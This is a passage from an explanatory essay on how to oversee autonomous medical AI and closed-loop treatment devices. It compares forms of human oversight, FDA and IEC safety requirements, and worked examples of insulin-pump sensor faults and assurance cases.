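Some critics also suspect manufacturers' motives. In Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, Ankeet Tanna calls the clinician in the loop "a crutch for manufacturers to defer risk out of their products" and says manufacturers use it to keep their devices in a low regulatory class. EU law sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and a higher class generally brings closer scrutiny. Toro-Tobon and colleagues likewise say the arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article, proposes moving liability back towards the makers of AI products.

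Companies have an incentive to leave the last step to a person, even one who will almost always agree, because they can face less regulation that way. Under the EU regulation, therapeutic closed-loop systems are in class III, while software that only recommends a dose can be in a lower class. In the United States, as Price explains, some software that only informs a clinician does not legally count as a device if the clinician has enough information to evaluate its advice.

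That does not show how many companies do this deliberately, and Hardian offers no data. Hardian also advises manufacturers. It urges them to make bolder claims backed by more evidence, work a consultancy could help with, and its leading example, Oxipit, is a client. Oxipit's class IIb software reports normal chest X-rays by itself, while a human regularly audits a sample. Evidence for the charge would have to come from manufacturers' risk files, which would show whether they had left clinicians to manage hazards that a feasible design change could have removed.

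### Hazards that nobody imagined

The argument for relying on safe design holds only if design measures can lower the risk, but designers cannot plan or test for a hazard they have not thought of.

Engineers can sometimes limit harm without foreseeing its cause. They could have capped the vasopressor dose in the blood pressure controller that concealed a patient's bleeding, simply because too much of the drug can starve tissues of blood. If the cap had been the dose that produced a resistance of 20 units, pressure would have dropped from 80 to 64 mmHg when blood flow fell to 3.2 litres a minute. That drop could have set off an alarm, even if nobody at the company had thought about bleeding. But if a glucose sensor read too high all night, a pump could give hours of unneeded insulin without any dose exceeding a cap.

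Supervisors may miss unexpected hazards too. The Regulatory Review describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A radiologist looking at one plausible result would have had little chance of noticing this, but comparing hospitals exposed the failure.

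Monitoring after release can find hazards that are too rare to show up in a trial or that no single clinician could detect. If a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year, a year-long trial of 300 people has about a 3% chance of including even one case. Among 30,000 users, about three cases would occur each year.

Monitoring can reveal a hazard only if somebody connects the resulting cases of harm with the device. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) says that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Even an obvious injury is not always reported to the FDA, and regular reporting does not cover problems such as worse performance in particular groups of patients. Monitoring therefore works well against unforeseen hazards only where manufacturers and regulators have set it up properly, and even then some patients are harmed before anyone finds the fault.

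A supervisor can sometimes help a patient without understanding the hazard. A parent who finds a child with diabetes shaking and sweating can give sugar without knowing whether the sensor, the pump or the software has failed. The parent has to be nearby, and the harm has to become visible while there is still time to treat it, but the parent doesn't need to have approved the dose.

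## The case for matching oversight to autonomy and consequence

People who take a middle position in the dispute argue that oversight should depend on what a device does, how fast it acts and the consequences of an error. In their view, a surgeon deciding on an operation and a pump adjusting insulin overnight need different kinds of oversight. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that protection should increase with the AI's authority and the potential harm, and should also reflect how urgent the treatment is and whether it is reversible. *Balancing Innovation and Control* proposes tiers of oversight proportionate to the harm a patient could suffer, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also ties oversight to risk and context.

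These considerations can conflict. The risk of a severe and permanent error is a reason to have someone approve an action first, but there may not be time. Removing a thyroid and delivering a defibrillator shock are both serious, but the surgery can usually wait for a second opinion and the shock cannot. A scheme based only on severity would require the same oversight for both, which would be wrong for one of them.

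### Levels of autonomy

Bitterman and colleagues proposed grading medical AI in levels, as regulators already do with self-driving cars. The level depends on who is responsible for noticing and responding to medical events, whether a backup decision-maker is expected and available, and how narrowly the AI is limited to particular medical fields, health systems and patient populations. At level 3, a clinician serves as the backup, and liability for an error depends on whether the AI caused it directly or the clinician did after stepping in. A level 5 system would work by itself in any medical setting. Bitterman and colleagues thought this unlikely to be safe in the near term, because developers would have to repeat the clinical evaluation for each new field and population.

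In closed-loop insulin delivery, the patient is the "expected" backup at night but is "available" only if an alarm wakes them.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) offers a later scale for large language models. It runs from explaining what an MRI scan is to drafting an order and queuing it for a clinician's signature. An insulin pump is beyond the top of that scale because it delivers the dose without a signature.

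A level describes how much a system does alone. Someone still has to decide what the people around it should do.

### Six forms of oversight

| Form | When a person acts | A task it fits | A task it does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before every action | Diagnosing cancer from a biopsy | Adjusting insulin every few minutes |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | During treatment | Automated anaesthesia in theatre | Delivering a defibrillator shock |
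| Clinician-set limits | Before treatment, and at later reviews | Delivering a defibrillator shock | Interpreting a thyroid scan |
| Review of a sample | After some of the actions | Renewing routine prescriptions | Allocating a donor kidney |
| Review on appeal | After a decision, if someone asks | Allocating a donor kidney | Controlling blood pressure during surgery |
| Automatic deferral | Before acting on uncertain or risky cases | Reading bowel biopsies | Treating an unstable patient in intensive care |

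Approval suits a biopsy because the pathologist has time to look and a wrong answer could lead to needless surgery or untreated cancer. Live monitoring suits anaesthesia because an anaesthetist is in the room and can take over the dosing. A defibrillator's shock is over before anyone could stop it, but limits suit the device because a cardiologist programs its thresholds in advance. Limits don't suit a thyroid scan, which has no comparable number to cap.

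One device can use several forms of oversight. With an insulin system, for example, the clinician could set limits, the patient could stop the system, and the manufacturer could review a sample of its data.

### Supervising AI like a nurse practitioner

American nurse practitioners can diagnose and prescribe, under oversight that varies by state. Some states let them practise independently, some require a collaborative agreement with a physician, and some require a physician's supervision. In *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022) propose three corresponding tiers of oversight for AI that diagnoses or treats by itself, with the FDA assigning each product to a tier.

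An independent product could perform its authorised functions without a physician. Under a collaborative protocol, a physician at the practice would decide which functions to switch on and how much to check. The physician might let the AI treat basic high blood pressure alone but take a larger part when the patient has recently had a heart attack. If the AI diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics, the physician might check every tenth prescription and all those for children. Under a supervisory protocol, a physician would review every decision before it took effect.

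Morrell and colleagues cite a systematic review that found independent nurse practitioners increased access to care without lowering its quality. They expect similar benefits from independent AI, and perhaps larger ones, because software can treat many patients at once, but it can also repeat the same mistake with all of them. A nurse practitioner's licence also requires broad clinical training, which gives some reason to expect sensible behaviour in an unfamiliar case. An AI's test results on ear infections give less reason to expect this.

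The scheme also has a problem with fast devices. Morrell and colleagues suggest basing the minimum tier on an international risk classification. An AI that treats a non-serious condition could be independent, one that treats a serious condition would need at least a collaborative protocol, and one that treats a critical condition would always need a supervisory protocol. A physician would then have to review each defibrillator shock in advance, and the same rule would apply to an AI that controlled blood pressure in intensive care. The tiers would work better if the FDA also considered how long the patient could wait for a physician's review.

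### Checking a sample

Utah is testing a scheme that loosens oversight in stages as experience accumulates. An AI agent from the company Doctronic assesses requests to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs used in chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. Fortune (2026) instead gives the first threshold as 250 renewals in each category of medication, and adds that physicians later review 10% of interactions.

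Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after five months. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

If physicians would dispute the remaining 9% of recommended renewals, or 90 of every 1,000, a random 10% check would find about nine of them and miss the other 81. Some of those disputes may reflect differences in preference, or the AI may have been right, but nine disputes in 100 reviewed cases would still be enough reason for the company to investigate. Sampling is therefore good at revealing a common fault, but it protects future patients better than those already treated.

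This is tolerable for a routine prescription renewal that a pharmacist or doctor can correct later. It is a poor way to oversee the allocation of a donor kidney, because finding the error a month later does not return the organ to the patient who should have had it.

### Review on appeal

*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a human review an AI's decision only when someone affected by it appeals. The appeal could come from the patient, a relative, a doctor or an insurer. This would save scarce expert time and give patients a say. Appeals might also reveal information that the algorithm lacked and that a reviewer routinely approving every case could miss.

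In their kidney example, an algorithm might reasonably account for the distance between donor and recipient, but Hawaii is so far from the mainland that its patients may wait unusually long for an organ. A reviewer could decide that this justifies an exception. The patient has an obvious reason to raise the point, and a human does not need to recheck every ordinary case.

Cohen and colleagues borrow other features from the courts. The reviewer might overturn the AI only for a clear error on a question of pure accuracy, such as whether to flag a spot on an X-ray, but would decide a question of fairness afresh. Reviewers could also consider many appeals together, which could expose a pattern that might not be apparent in a single case. For example, one hospital algorithm used past spending as a measure of medical need and so recommended too little help for Black patients, on whom hospitals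 had spent less.

An appeal depends on somebody suspecting a mistake, and a patient whose scan the AI wrongly classifies as normal has no reason to. People with money and confidence may also appeal more often, so Cohen and colleagues suggest free assistants, similar to public defenders. They acknowledge that little research directly compares appeals with other ways of involving humans. Appeals are also of limited use for closed-loop control, because a patient under anaesthesia cannot object to a change in blood pressure treatment until they wake, when it is too late for an appeal to matter.

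### Letting the system hand over difficult cases

Automatic deferral sends a case to a person before a mistake happens. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending each case to the AI alone, a clinician alone, or both together. Its example is COBIx, a tool that reads slides of bowel biopsies, about 30–40% of which are normal. Blurred slides and samples containing the wrong tissue would go straight to a pathologist. COBIx would report some normal biopsies by itself and support the pathologist on others.

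The simplest way to sort cases is by the AI's confidence score. Jia and colleagues cite a study by Leibig and colleagues in which this approach improved sensitivity (the share of disease found) by 2.6% and specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) by 1.0%, compared with unaided radiologists. However, neural networks often give wrong answers high confidence scores. Jia and colleagues therefore also consider the patient's history, the importance of the decision and the mistakes that the AI and humans are each known to make. A suspected cancer would go to a pathologist even if the AI's confidence score was high. Some AI tools for prostate biopsies perform poorly on particular variants of cancer, so a designer could also send those cases to people.

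*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a similar arrangement for prostate MRI, in which uncertain scans go to manual review and users can send other scans to a radiologist if the image is poor or the result looks wrong.

Jia and colleagues consider intensive care less suitable, because patients vary so much and need adjustments in real time. Delay is also a problem for closed loops. A biopsy slide can wait days for review, but a patient who depends on a vasopressor still needs it while the controller waits for someone to take over. Deferral is therefore safe in a closed loop only if the device has a safe fallback in the meantime.

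### Can the overseer actually oversee?

Each of these forms of oversight can fail if the person assigned to it cannot do the job. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) argue that involving a clinician is not enough to make oversight meaningful. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions: the overseer must know the system, have time to check its recommendations, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice.

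A sleeping insulin user clearly has one of the four conditions, authority, because they have the right to suspend their own pump. They may also know the system well and know that they went for a long run that evening, but they cannot see the current glucose reading or the next dose, have no time to assess that dose, and cannot press a button. An alarm can supply the missing conditions by waking them, but only if it detects the problem. If the sensor reads too high while glucose is falling, the low-glucose alarm may stay silent. Even once awake, the user can stop further insulin and eat sugar but cannot remove the insulin already delivered. Overnight safety therefore has to rest mainly on limits and protections in place before bedtime.

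An anaesthetist in theatre can meet all four conditions. She understands the drugs and the patient, but she needs to know what the controller is doing, including whether it is steadily raising the dose to keep the reading normal. She is present throughout, though a difficult airway or sudden bleeding may take all her attention just when the controller also requires supervision. She normally has the authority to switch to manual control, and she can do so if the device hands over control smoothly and the drugs are within reach. The manufacturer and the hospital determine much of her ability to oversee the controller through the display, the controls, the staffing and the training.

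### Where there are few clinicians

Whether anyone meets the four conditions also depends on where the device is used. *Who's really in the loop* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a June 2026 *Lancet* article in which Abulibdeh and colleagues call human-in-the-loop oversight more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. They argue this because AI can magnify existing inequities, a lone reviewer who is supposed to be neutral may miss harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once, and clinicians lack the time and freedom to question the output properly. They add that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that requiring a clinician to be continuously available is unrealistic and may increase risk.

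Kabata points out that people often deploy AI in remote areas because medical expertise is missing there. This is a problem for Morrell and colleagues, who assume that a physician will be available in most, if not all, of the places that use autonomous AI.

Yet the participants in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* insisted on human validation, partly because developers often train models on data from richer countries. Their concern is a good reason to have local experts test a system on local patients and keep checking its results, but it does not mean that an expert must approve every output. If a clinic's only doctor took three minutes to review each of 100 AI decisions a day, the reviews would take five hours. Reviewing every tenth decision would take half an hour, leaving time to examine the cases the AI deferred.

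Abulibdeh and colleagues want larger changes. They propose that clinicians treat AI as one voice in their deliberations, that communities be able to suspend harmful systems, and that the organisations that design and deploy AI bear more of the liability. The power to suspend a system is also a form of oversight, and a community can exercise it without a doctor supervising every patient.

### Nominal approval, and who does the grading

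Critics of mandatory review suspect that a graded scheme will have the same weaknesses. In the top tier, a clinician still approves everything, and Toro-Tobon and colleagues doubt that clinicians can care for patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors at the same time. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that a nominal human checkpoint can satisfy procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence almost unchanged. Official language can further obscure how much human oversight remains. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, a state senator says the program upholds the principle of "doctor, not device", although its later phases let the AI renew most prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

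The reply to this objection is to specify the oversight and test it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* calls on institutions to define who reviews a decision, when, with what information and with what power to reverse it. Yu would judge a safeguard by whether it works in the conditions where the patient needs it. On that view, a hospital that finds its reviewers cannot detect errors should change the form of oversight or stop using the device, rather than count their signatures as protection. This answers the objection in principle, but it requires evidence that hospitals may have little incentive to collect.

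Supporters of mandatory review worry about who will assign the grades, because manufacturers will argue for low ones. Morrell and colleagues want the FDA to assign them after considering risk, the quality of the evidence and whether the test data represent the intended patients, but they do not say how to weigh these factors. Under a collaborative protocol, the local physician makes many of the remaining choices, which adds to the governance work that Price says already falls too heavily on individual clinicians.

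Every rule involves some grading. Under the WMA's exception for "specific, well-defined tasks", someone must decide which tasks qualify, and a manufacturer relying on safe design must persuade a regulator that the residual risk is acceptable. A graded scheme at least makes the decision visible, so doctors and patients can dispute it. It also needs a way to correct a grade that turns out to be too low. Morrell and colleagues would let a regulator revoke a collaborative or supervisory protocol after complaints, and let the FDA reassess a learning algorithm if an unplanned software change gives it a new use. Neither measure would apply to an independent product whose results slowly worsened, because it has no protocol to revoke and its use has not changed.

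## How safety is designed in and shown before use

If a device is to act without anyone's approval, its manufacturer must first show that it will stay safe when a part fails or a patient responds unexpectedly. Two documents set out how to do this for closed-loop devices. The FDA's guidance of September 2023 gives optional recommendations. *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), usually called IEC 60601-1-10, is the amended version of a technical standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 2007. Manufacturers must meet the standard's requirements to claim compliance with it. The FDA recommends following the standard or an equivalent method.

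The standard exists partly because ordinary software testing is not enough. IEC warns that classical methods may not keep risk acceptable "under all clinical and physiologic conditions". A program can meet its specification and still harm a patient whose body responds differently from what the engineers expected. The work therefore begins with a list of the ways a patient could come to harm.

### Finding the hazards

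The FDA sorts the causes of harm into those that come from the patient, the device and the user.

Patients respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response can change from day to day. The FDA wants manufacturers to work out the range of responses for normal and worst-case conditions, for example from the clinical literature. A treatment may also have effects that the device doesn't measure, such as the slowed breathing caused by opioid painkillers.

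Devices can fail in several ways: a sensor can pick up noise, a pump can deliver a different amount than the controller specified, components can lose their connection to each other, and someone can attack the software. A sensor that is accurate enough for a bedside display may not be accurate enough for a controller, because a nurse can repeat an odd reading before acting, while a controller without a suitable check will act on it.

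Often the sensor provides only an indirect measure of the variable the device should control. A device that gives oxygen to newborns should control the oxygen in their arterial blood, but continuous blood sampling may be impossible, so the device relies on a pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen through the skin. The FDA notes that these estimates can become less accurate when oxygen is low, which is when the baby most needs the right dose.

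The user-related hazards bear most directly on the dispute over human oversight. The FDA names four. One is the automation bias that Price described in clinicians, and the others are:

- *complacency*, or watching the device less closely because it seems reliable
- *loss of situational awareness*, or losing track of the state of the patient or the device
- *skill degradation*, or forgetting how to do a task that the device now does

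All four make the person who is supposed to be the safeguard less able to act as one. For example, a nurse who has not adjusted a vasopressor by hand for a year may have to do it when the controller fails. The guidance contains no estimate of how often this happens.

Any list of hazards may be incomplete. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the agency's 2021 draft listed eight factors to consider in a sensor's performance. GE asked the agency to add gradual drift in calibration, and Medtronic asked it to add sensor failure. The FDA included both in the final version, so in this case the companies' comments made the guidance stricter. Both are basic problems, and it is a little worrying that a specialist agency had left them out.

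The same fault can do very different amounts of harm. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an infusion pump, whose hazards include a wrongly entered dose, a blocked tube that the pump detects too late and a misleading alarm. How much each hazard matters depends on the patient and how busy the staff are. A manufacturer therefore has to analyse the device together with the people and places it is meant for.

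### Limits, checks and alarms

Engineers first try to address each hazard by changing the design, following the order of priority in ISO 14971. The simplest change is a limit. The FDA's examples include a maximum and minimum dose, a maximum rate of change, and a limit on total treatment over time, including treatment the body has not yet responded to. The last limit matters most for treatments that act slowly, such as insulin.

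Before automatic control begins, the device should have enough information about the patient to treat them safely. The FDA calls such requirements *entrance criteria*. An insulin system might require a recent glucose reading and the patient's usual dose. When automatic control ends, the device should give the user the information needed to take over. It should also show clearly which mode it is in, since a user who wrongly thinks the controller is running may not treat the patient.

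Plausibility checks detect bad readings. Software can reject a glucose value that no living patient could have, or a jump too fast to be real. It can also treat a signal that stays exactly the same for too long as a fault, but the time limit is hard to choose. A shorter limit reduces how long the controller acts on a false reading, but causes more false alarms on nights when glucose really is steady.

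A second sensor reduces risk, but by less if the same problem can affect both sensors. Suppose each sensor fails on one night in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail on the same night about once in a million nights. But if one failure in ten comes from something that affects both, such as a bad manufacturing batch, both will fail about once in 10,000 nights, a hundred times as often. When two sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which is right. An insulin controller could use the lower reading, which would protect against a sensor stuck high but give the patient too little insulin whenever a sensor read too low.

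Alarms depend on someone responding, and a closed loop can keep an alarm from going off. In the earlier bleeding example, the controller would hold blood pressure steady, so the ordinary low-pressure alarm would not sound. The FDA recommends showing current and past doses, and warning the user when the device has been at its maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching its target. In the bleeding example, that warning would come only after the dose reached its maximum.

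Devices must also stay safe when any single part fails. *Functional safety*, an explainer by the consultancy Johner Institute, traces this rule to the general standard for medical electrical equipment and to the EU Medical Device Regulation. Hidden faults make the rule harder to meet. If an alarm's loudspeaker breaks and nobody notices, a later sensor failure is the second fault, and no alarm will sound. The FDA therefore recommends that the instructions explain how to check, before use, that the sensors, pumps and safety features are working.

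### The stuck sensor: a simplified example

A hypothetical insulin pump illustrates how these measures work together. It normally delivers 1 unit an hour, which keeps the patient's glucose steady, and can deliver at most 3 units an hour. One unit lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL one night when the sensor sticks at a high value. The controller raises the insulin rate to the cap, which gives the patient 2 units an hour more than needed. If the software detects the fault after 30 minutes and returns the pump to its normal rate, the patient has received 1 excess unit. That unit will lower glucose by 50 mg/dL to 70, about the threshold for low glucose.

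If nobody detects the fault for three hours, the patient gets 6 excess units of insulin, enough in theory to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL. Glucose cannot fall that far from 120 mg/dL, but the excess is far more than it takes to cause a medical emergency.

The general rule is:

worst fall = (cap − normal rate) × detection time × sensitivity

For the 30-minute fault, the predicted fall in glucose is (3 − 1) × 0.5 × 50 = 50 mg/dL. The formula leaves out food, exercise and the body's defences against low glucose. It gives the eventual fall rather than the fall at the moment of detection, because insulin keeps working for hours after delivery.

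Even so, the rule helps in choosing a design. To keep glucose from falling by more than 50 mg/dL in the worst case, the software must detect the fault within half an hour. Lowering the cap to 2 units would allow a full hour, but it would also slow treatment when glucose really was high. Bringing a patient from 250 to 120 mg/dL takes 2.6 extra units, which the pump can deliver in 78 minutes with the higher cap and 156 minutes with the lower one.

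If a limit on total insulin kept the pump from giving more than 1 excess unit in any three hours, a three-hour fault could lower glucose by at most 50 mg/dL, even if it went undetected throughout. This limit too would slow treatment of real high glucose, in this case greatly.

The effect of a fault also depends on how sensitive the patient is to insulin. For someone twice as sensitive, the same half-hour fault lowers glucose by 100 mg/dL, from 120 to 20. To protect this patient equally well, the software would have to detect the fault in 15 minutes, or the clinician would have to set a lower cap.

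Detection time has to include any delay before the dose changes. Suppose the software finds the fault after 30 minutes but only sounds an alarm, and the patient takes another 45 minutes to wake up and respond. The fault has then lasted 1.25 hours, and glucose could have fallen by as much as 125 mg/dL. Whether the pump corrects the dose itself or waits for the patient to respond can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the sensor.

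### Why stopping treatment is not always safe

Once the device has detected a fault, it needs a fallback mode. For the insulin pump, switching off may be suitable for an hour or so. Withholding the normal dose for an hour after the 30-minute fault would reduce delivery by 1 unit and roughly offset the excess, though with a delay. But a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for many hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Switching off other treatments can cause harm sooner.

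| Treatment | Danger of stopping it | Possible fallback | How long the fallback might last unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | High glucose and acid build-up over hours | The patient's normal rate | Perhaps overnight |
| Vasopressor | Blood pressure may collapse within minutes | The dose that recently kept pressure steady | Minutes |
| Anaesthetic during surgery | The patient may wake | A fixed dose | Only until the anaesthetist takes over |
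| Extra oxygen | The patient may run short of oxygen | A fixed oxygen level | Depends on how ill the patient is |
| Opioid painkiller | Pain returns | Stopping delivery | Until someone can treat the pain |

The FDA recommends a minimum of 21% oxygen, the proportion in ordinary air, for a device that controls oxygen along with anaesthetic gas. The opioid is the exception in the table because too much can stop a patient's breathing. In the final draft of the standard's 2020 amendment, IEC describes equipment that stops a sedative or opioid infusion when blood oxygen or breathing falls too low. IEC does not count this as a closed-loop system because the equipment can only stop the drug. It would count the equipment as closed-loop if it could also restart the infusion when the patient recovered.

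The FDA says that a device that loses its sensor can continue treatment at a predetermined level while notifying the user. For an insulin pump, the patient's normal rate is a better choice than the latest rate. If a stuck reading had raised the rate to 3 units an hour, staying there would prolong the overdose. A patient on a vasopressor may have no normal rate, because their needs can change within hours. The best available choice may then be the dose from just before the readings became unreliable, provided the software can tell when that was.

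A fallback that depends on a person also has to suit that person. The FDA tells manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react, whether they have access to the controls and what training they need. The user should see why the system switched modes, how much of the drug the patient has received and how the patient's vital signs have changed.

Returning to automatic control can also be risky. Suppose the patient injects 2 units by hand while the pump is in fallback mode. If the controller restarts without a record of that injection, it may give another 2 units for the same high reading, lowering glucose by 200 mg/dL instead of 100. The FDA recommends that the device ask the user about manual injections before it resumes automatic control.

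### What each test can show

Manufacturers then have to show that the design works. Engineers distinguish *verification*, which shows that the device meets its specifications, from *validation*, which shows that those specifications meet users' needs. A pump that reliably detects a stuck sensor within an hour, as specified, would pass verification but fail validation if its patients could tolerate a stuck sensor for only half an hour.

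**Mathematical analysis** can show whether a controller will settle or swing back and forth. For example, a controller might adjust a blood pressure drug at regular intervals, each time aiming to correct half of the remaining gap between the patient's pressure and the target. In an average patient whose pressure is 20 mmHg too low, the gap shrinks to 10, then 5, then 2.5. In a patient who responds five times as strongly, each correction is 2.5 times the gap, so pressure goes from 20 below the target to 30 above it, then to 45 below, and the swings keep growing.

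In this simple loop, the swings die away as long as the patient responds less than four times as strongly as average. Engineers call that factor of four the *gain margin*. If the controller uses readings that are one step old, the margin drops to two, which is why slow sensors and slow-acting drugs are a problem.

Such calculations cover every patient who fits the equations, which no trial can do. But real patients do not fit them exactly, and real pumps have maximum rates. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their simplifications limit the results. Stability also has nothing to do with whether the reading is true, and a perfectly stable controller can hold a false reading on target all night. (For controllers built with machine learning, the FDA makes no specific recommendations on design, but it does ask manufacturers to describe the model and its training, and to show that the training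 and test patients represent the intended ones.)

**Virtual patients** allow engineers to test far more situations. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a typical procedure. Researchers write equations for the relevant part of the body, vary the numbers in them widely to create many synthetic patients, and run the controller on each one. For insulin pumps, the equations track glucose and insulin as they move between compartments that represent parts of the body. Engineers can simulate a thousand sleeping patients whose sensors are stuck for three hours, a test that would be unethical on real people.

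Simulation results are only as reliable as the model's equations. For example, a hot bath can speed up the absorption of insulin from under the skin, and a model that leaves this out will not reveal the hazard, however many times it is run. Using the same model to design and test the controller is also risky, because a mistaken assumption would favour the controller both times. The FDA says that the two models will generally differ, with the test model often the more detailed, and recommends checking the test model's predictions against data that the modellers did not use to build it. The IEC amendment requires manufacturers who use a model to justify it, identify its limitations and characterise its uncertainty.

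**Hardware-in-the-loop testing** connects the real device to a mathematical model of a patient. The pump delivers actual fluid, instruments measure the flow, and a computer calculates what the insulin would do to glucose. The computer then generates the signal that a sensor would send to the controller. This can expose problems that a pure simulation misses, such as a pump that starts late or delivers small doses inaccurately. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a 2011 review, noted that the pumps of the time were less accurate at low volumes. The test equipment may add delays of its own, which the FDA recommends measuring and accounting for.

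**Animal studies** use a living body instead of equations, and it can respond in ways that nobody modelled. The pig experiment in *Fully automated life support* was useful because several treatment loops could affect the same circulation at once. The FDA wants manufacturers to justify their choice of animal and to explain how its anatomy, its variability and the length of the experiment differ from human use. An experiment lasting a few hours, for example, is weak evidence about a patient who will spend a week on the device.

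Human-factors tests examine whether people use the device correctly. The FDA recommends test scenarios that can reveal complacency and automation bias. It also says that if the instructions tell the user to recognise a dangerous situation and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that relying on the user adequately controls the risk.

It is hard to show that nurses will respond to an alarm in time. Suppose 20 nurses take part in a simulation and all 20 do so. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. The nurses also knew they were being tested, and had probably not spent the previous three months watching the device work perfectly. The FDA accepts that manufacturers may need to run these tests during actual care instead.

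**Clinical trials** test the whole system, using the finished device with real patients and users. They can show whether patients do better than with ordinary care. They are poor at finding rare faults, as the earlier calculation for a 300-person trial showed, and no ethics committee would let researchers leave a patient's falling glucose untreated to see how low it goes. The FDA gives no specific advice on designing these trials because the devices and their risks vary so much.

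Trial results can also make a controller look better than it is if researchers watched the data and corrected the dose. The device's log can help show how much they contributed. The IEC amendment requires a means of recording the target, the controller's output and the measured variable, and the FDA suggests recording the number of clinician interventions too. A trial with very few interventions is much better evidence of how the device would perform alone.

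### Putting the evidence into an assurance case

An *assurance case* organises these results into an argument that somebody else can check. It states a claim about the device, explains why the claim should be true, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each step. The idea is more than 50 years old, according to Deevy, de Moraes Machado and colleagues (2023), in *Separating Technological and Clinical Safety Assurance for Medical Devices*, though its use for medical devices still varies by country and regulator. A small part of the case for the invented pump might look like this:

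| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A stuck sensor will not take the patient's glucose below 70 mg/dL |
| Argument | The cap limits excess insulin to 2 units an hour. The software detects the fault within 30 minutes and returns the pump to its normal rate |
| Evidence | Measurements of the pump at its cap; hardware tests with a frozen sensor signal; records of the switch to fallback mode |
| Assumptions | Glucose is at least 120 mg/dL when the fault begins. One unit lowers it by no more than 50. The normal rate is right for the patient, who takes no other insulin |

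A critic should check the assumptions first. If glucose is 90 when the sensor sticks, the same fault lowers it to 40, even though every test in the table was accurate. Engineers call this kind of doubt a *defeater*. Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe research that uses large language models to look for defeaters, and they propose a framework in which the models draft and criticise safety material but human experts decide what to accept. They have not yet reported an evaluation of the framework.

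The safety case must also be updated when the product changes. Suppose the software treats six identical readings as a fault, and the sensor sends one every five minutes, so detection takes about 30 minutes. If an update saves battery power by sending a reading every ten minutes, detection takes an hour, and the worst-case fall in glucose doubles to 100 mg/dL. The update could work as intended and still invalidate the safety claim. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore stress traceability, the linking of each safety claim to the requirements, design decisions and tests behind it, so that engineers can see what a change affects.

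### One case for the device, another for its use

Deevy and colleagues propose splitting the assurance case in two. They were working on a machine that uses focused ultrasound, guided by MRI, to destroy tissue such as fibroids in the uterus. They would use a technological assurance case to argue that the machine delivers the specified energy to the specified place, and a separate clinical case to argue that this energy treats a particular condition safely and effectively in a range of patients.

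The clinical case can refer to the technological one, but not the reverse, so a manufacturer could use the same technological case to support several treatments. The idea for this split came from the nuclear industry, where many countries require separate control and safety systems so that engineers can keep the safety system simple and certify it independently. Deevy and colleagues say that their split seems to reduce complexity, but they present only the top levels of one example and no measurements. Two of the six researchers worked for the company that makes the machine.

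In the stuck-sensor example, the technological case would show that the pump delivers no more than 1.5 units during a 30-minute fault. The clinical case would add that this patient needed only 0.5 units in that time, and that the extra unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. If a doctor wanted to use the pump for someone twice as sensitive to insulin, only the clinical case would need to be revised.

The technological and clinical cases are harder to separate for closed loops than for ultrasound. Deevy and colleagues define the technological side as a machine that gives predictable outputs for given inputs, but a closed-loop controller's next input depends on how the patient responded to its last output. The blood pressure controller that was stable in one patient and unstable in another ran the same software in both. Stability therefore belongs in the clinical case, or at least in the connection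 between the two cases.

The clinical case should also cover the human overseer. The same pump may have a nurse nearby in hospital but nobody awake at home, so evidence about whether someone will respond has to come from the place where patients will use it.

### When the case depends on a person

An assurance case lets reviewers check, for each hazard, whether safety depends on a person acting. When the sensor sticks, the software detects the fault and the pump returns to its normal rate automatically. If that rate is safe until morning, the case for this hazard does not rely on anyone overseeing the pump overnight. It still relies on the clinician who set the normal rate and the cap before the patient went to bed.

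A check for frozen readings will not detect slow sensor drift, because the signal still rises and falls normally. If a glucose sensor gradually comes to read 40 mg/dL too high and the controller is aiming for 110, the controller will hold the reading at 110 while the patient's real glucose is 70. Without a second sensor or some other way of detecting drift, the safety case has to rely on patients doing finger-prick tests, and the manufacturer needs evidence that they do them often enough.

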